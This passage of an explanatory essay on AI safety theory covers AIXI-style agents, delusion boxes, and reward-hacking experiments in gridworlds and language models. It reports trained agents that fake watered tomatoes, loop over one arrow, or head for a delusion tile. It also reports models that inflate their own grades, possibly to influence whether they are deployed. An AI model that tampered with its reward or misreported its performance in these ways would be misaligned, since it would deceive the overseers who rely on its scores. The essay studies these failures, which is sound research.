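where $\hat V(a)$ is the average result of earlier simulations with action $a$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, $T$ is the number of simulations that reached this point, $T_a$ is the number that then tried $a$, and $C$ is usually $\sqrt2$. Suppose that one action has averaged 0.6 over 90 simulations and another 0.4 over 10. Their scores are about 0.92 and 1.36, so the planner tries the neglected action next.

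The agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, called AIQI, uses neither a model of the world nor planning. For each possible action, it predicts its own return, the discounted reward it will collect over the next $H$ steps. It takes the action with the highest predicted return, except in a small fraction $\tau$ of steps, when it chooses at random.

If AIQI's hypotheses include the true pattern of returns that its own behaviour produces, a condition called a grain of truth, it eventually acts within any chosen margin of the best possible value. No deterministic policy, including AIXI, can guarantee this for margins below 1/4. The general agent is no more practical than AIXI, because its guarantee needs the grain of truth, which a reflective oracle can supply. But a version that uses context-tree weighting, AIQI-CTW, runs on a computer.

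| Agent | Policy outside the world? | Reward in the percept? | What it learns from | How far it looks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXItl | Yes | Yes | Policies of up to $l$ bits, judged by AIXI's prior | A fixed lifetime |
| MC-AIXI-CTW | Yes | Yes | Patterns in recent bits | 2 to 12 steps in the tasks below |
| AIQI | Yes | Yes | A broad class of return predictors | $H$ steps |
| AIQI-CTW | Yes | Yes | Patterns in recent bits | 2 to 12 steps in the tasks below |

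The two runnable agents, AIQI-CTW and MC-AIXI-CTW, have been tested on rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, simplified poker, and a search for a goal on a 4-by-4 grid. Over eight runs of each task, AIQI-CTW did better with the same computing time because it spends none on planning. MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally, but only with far more computation. None of the tasks lets the agent tamper with its reward or damage itself, so the results don't show whether either agent would avoid these failures.

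AIQI's estimates include the results of whatever it actually does later, so repeated interference with its actions would lower those estimates. But its random exploration is dangerous near an anvil. If one of four possible actions dropped the anvil on AIQI, the 1 per cent exploration rate used in the experiments would make it take that action with a probability of at least 0.25 per cent per step. Its chance of surviving 1,000 steps would be at most about 8 per cent, even if it predicted the damage perfectly. The optimality guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it compares AIQI only with what is still achievable after the accident.

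AIQI can also undervalue an action after watching another player use it badly. Suppose a game gives a reward of 1 for choosing action 1 at every step, 0 for starting with action 1 and then deviating, and 0.3 for starting with any other action. When the other player starts with action 1, it keeps choosing it to the end only 15 per cent of the time. After watching many such games, AIQI values starting with action 1 at 0.15, so it prefers another action. An agent that modelled the rules would predict a reward of 1 for choosing action 1 at every step.

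### Does a small AIXI use the delusion box?

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) puts small versions of AIXI in a maze on a 10-by-10 grid. One tile has a hidden dispenser that gives a reward of 100 three times out of four. The agent loses 1 for stepping on an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. It senses only whether each neighbouring tile is a wall.

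In the simplest version, the agent knows the map but not where the dispenser is. It starts with 100 equally weighted hypotheses, one for each tile. It plans six steps ahead with 600 simulations per action. Every result is an average over 50 runs.

These agents effectively stopped exploring after about 150 steps. Stopping is sensible once an agent has found the only dispenser, but in a 20-by-20 maze with several dispensers, one agent settled for a poor one and never found a better one. An agent can therefore stop exploring too early even with a computable prior.

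Thompson sampling, which is meant to fix too little exploration, did worse than the small AIXI here. In the experiments in *AIXIjs*, the thesis that accompanies the paper, none of the 50 Thompson sampling runs found the dispenser within 50 steps. The agent waits on each tile it picks before trying another, and it can't plan a route to a tile more than six steps away.

The thesis also includes a simple delusion box, a blue tile that makes every later percept maximally rewarding. The agent starts by searching for the dispenser, but once the tile is within its six-step planning range, it heads straight there. Afterwards it has no incentive to do anything useful. In the standard grid, standing on the dispenser gives an average reward of 75 per step, compared with the tile's maximum of 100, so the agent would still have preferred the tile if it had found the dispenser first.

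As in the ten-step example, the delusion appears with a computable prior and a short horizon, but this agent has to learn. It heads for the tile before stepping on it, so its model must already include the tile's effect. The short horizon only delays the delusion until the agent comes near the tile. The demonstration doesn't include an agent with a different goal in the same maze, so it can't establish by itself that percept-based reward is the cause.

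### Agents that learn by trial and error

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small worlds that score the agent in two ways, with a reward it observes and a hidden performance function that measures what the designers want. In one world, the agent has to water tomatoes, which dry out at random, and it gets reward for those that look watered. It can also use a bucket that makes every tomato look watered, even the dry ones.

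Leike and colleagues tested two neural-network agents of the time, A2C and Rainbow. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but they scored poorly on the hidden measure in worlds where it differed from the reward, including the tomato garden. The researchers expected this, since neither agent has any mechanism for pursuing a goal it doesn't observe.

A2C and Rainbow can discover the bucket by accident and then learn to return to it, without weighing hypotheses about the world or searching through possible futures. An agent can therefore use a delusion box without understanding it.

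Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the same worlds into text and gave them to four language models without training them on the tasks. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps. The tomato garden produced these average scores:

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
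| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |

Qwen3-235B-Instruct's identical scores suggest that it never used the bucket. The other models' gaps are harder to interpret, because the prompts showed only the grid and the available actions. A model that doesn't know its job is to water tomatoes may step on the bucket without intending to cheat. In a boat-racing task, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, so some of its poor performance came from not knowing the goal.

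Training gives clearer evidence. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the other worlds. Before training, the models did badly on both the observed reward and the hidden score, with no gap between the two. In the boat race, which rewards crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, they learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. The two largest models ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0.

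For comparison, Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and got an observed reward of 24 and a hidden score of 48, so the observed reward hardly distinguishes racing from stepping back and forth. This fault lies in the reward function, since stepping back and forth, unlike the bucket, doesn't falsify anything the agent observes.

### What happens when a language model grades itself?

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested tampering more directly. Their models answered a question and then graded their own answer between 0 and 1. In one version of the experiment, this grade was the model's reward.

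In theory, a model that can set its own score is in the same position as an agent that knows it has a delusion box, because giving itself full marks always gets it more reward than honest but imperfect work.

Two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, were trained on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. A summary's accuracy is how closely its wording matches a reference summary. Training lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples under three conditions.

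| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What determines its reward? | Result for summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside measure | Reward and accuracy both about 0.20 |
| Honest | Yes | An outside measure | Grades about 0.55 above accuracy |
| Selfgrade | Yes | Its own grade | Reward about 0.95, accuracy about 0.05 |

The Honest condition makes this experiment a good removal test because it uses the same two-step procedure as Selfgrade and differs only in whether the grade determines the reward. Grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 in Selfgrade and 0.55 in Honest. Control over the reward thus accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation, and the models were overconfident even without it.

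The Selfgrade models inflated their grades much less where answers are easier to check. For film reviews, their grades exceeded their accuracy by only about 0.20. In arithmetic, Mistral-7B kept an accuracy of 0.75 while inflating its grades, so a model can tamper with its grades and still do its task.

The models in the experiment can tamper just by writing a number, so they don't have to discover a route to their reward, defend their access to it or hide what they are doing. Africa and Ting also warn that larger models might behave differently, and that a model aware of its situation might inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it, even if the grades don't affect its reward.

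### Does a trained system try to maximise reward?

The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that trained systems need not aim at reward, a claim Cohen disputes. AIXI compares futures by the reward they contain, whereas a network in training receives reward only as a signal that changes its weights.

The training method in the self-grading experiment shows the difference. After each answer, it changes the network's weights $\theta$ in proportion to

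$$(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\text{output})$$

where $r$ is the reward, $b$ is a running average of recent rewards, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ points in the direction that makes the same output more likely. If the average is 0.2 and the model gives itself a 1, the factor is 0.8, and high grades become more likely. If it gives itself an honest 0.1, the factor is −0.1, and honest grades become less likely. Nothing in this rule requires the network to know what reward is or to plan for it.

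Africa and Ting's result could therefore mean that the models learned to seek reward, or that they only acquired a habit of writing high grades. A test to distinguish these would have to offer a new way to tamper that training never rewarded. An agent that plans for reward would use it as soon as it understood the effect, while one with only a habit would have no reason to. The agent in the maze passes this test, but only because its programmers gave it AIXI's decision rule.

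An incentive derived for AIXI shows which behaviour would earn the most reward. Training would strengthen that behaviour if the system happened to try it, so the incentive does not predict what every trained system will do.

*The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* (Wyeth, May 2026) is a reply to Turner. Wyeth grants that models probably rely on rules of thumb in very short tasks, but argues that long and varied tasks strongly favour exploring and planning for reward as AIXI does. Training might instead produce a stranger goal that earns as much reward, but Wyeth doesn't find this reassuring.

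Wyeth also makes an argument about generalisation in the discussion under *The AIXI perspective on AI safety* (March 2026). Training rewards a system for getting reward across a huge range of tasks, and people worry about such systems because they generalise well. Wyeth asks why a change of date would make a system switch goals without also disrupting its abilities.

Wyeth still sees ways a system could stop pursuing reward. Reward may no longer change the system's weights after deployment, or the system may reconsider its goals after realising that it is part of the physical world. It may also have been pursuing something else all along that merely coincided with reward during training. Wyeth now takes the last two possibilities less seriously, but doesn't claim to have ruled them out. The reply depends on an expectation about how training generalises, and the self-grading experiment can't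 test that expectation.

The March essay also argues more broadly for using AIXI to study AI safety. AIXI combines a predictor that nobody can reliably interpret with a planner that pursues reward. Developers similarly start with a language model whose predictions they only partly understand, then train it with rewards. Wyeth acknowledges that this second stage produces a policy whose planning cannot be inspected, so the comparison may overstate how much developers can see.

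A commenter objects that AIXI's definition lets designers specify any goal, whereas training may produce a different goal from the one they intended. Wyeth replies that AIXI can have a mistaken belief about what produces its rewards, and that a bad prior can prevent experience from correcting it. To an observer, this could look much like a mistaken goal. But Wyeth agrees that results about AIXI hold for real systems at best in the limit. Wyeth therefore prefers safety measures that might still work in agents that only roughly approximate AIXI, such as training on short-term feedback or making an agent pessimistic in unfamiliar situations.

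### Has anyone tested the anvil problem?

No published experiment seems to isolate the boundary assumption in an agent that can run on a computer. Several of the gridworlds come close, because their agents can lose control or end their own episodes.

In one test environment, an interruption tile has a 50 per cent chance of holding the agent in place until the episode ends. A button disables the interruption, but reaching it takes extra steps. The designers want an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden score of 41.27 and so seemed safe, but its reasoning shows that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect. After being interrupted, it concluded that it must have picked the object up.

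In another world, the agent has to reach a goal on an island, and stepping into the water ends the episode. Several of the smaller trained models learned to go to the water. Çağatan and Zhao suggest that the models confused water with the goal, since both end the episode, and that training reinforced the mistake because every extra step subtracts 1 from the reward. This behavior resembles the death-seeking that negative rewards produce in AIμ, and it doesn't require an agent to believe that it will survive.

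The closest case is a world in which a flask of whisky lies on the way to the goal. Drinking it gives the agent a reward of 5 but makes 90 per cent of its later actions random. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses this world and tells the agent only that the flask is an item worth 5, so the agent has to learn from experience that drinking makes its actions random.

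Two standard learning methods should disagree about the whisky. Q-learning values an action by the best the agent could do next, while Sarsa values it by what the agent actually does next. Leike and colleagues note that Q-learning is indifferent to having its actions overridden and Sarsa is not. Suppose the goal pays 50, each step costs 1, and the direct route takes 6 steps, while the way around the flask takes 8. An agent that ignores its future clumsiness expects

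$$50+5-6=49$$

from drinking and 42 from going around, so it drinks. If the random actions really stretch the journey to 30 steps, drinking is worth only 25, and an agent that has learned this goes around.

This is close to the difference between an agent that expects to go on choosing well and one that foresees losing control. But an agent can have AIXI's boundary without using Q-learning, and the 2017 baselines don't isolate this difference. Rainbow builds on Q-learning and A2C learns from its own behaviour, but they also differ in how they explore and what they store. Among the language models, GPT-5-mini averaged 47.87, above the estimated maximum of about 45, so its score doesn't show that it avoided the flask.

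The gridworlds also reset after every episode, so an agent that drowns can learn from it and try again. Testing the anvil argument properly would require two agents whose actions can permanently damage the programs that choose them. The agents would differ only in whether they foresee the damage. Both would have to learn about the danger from milder accidents, because neither would get another attempt.
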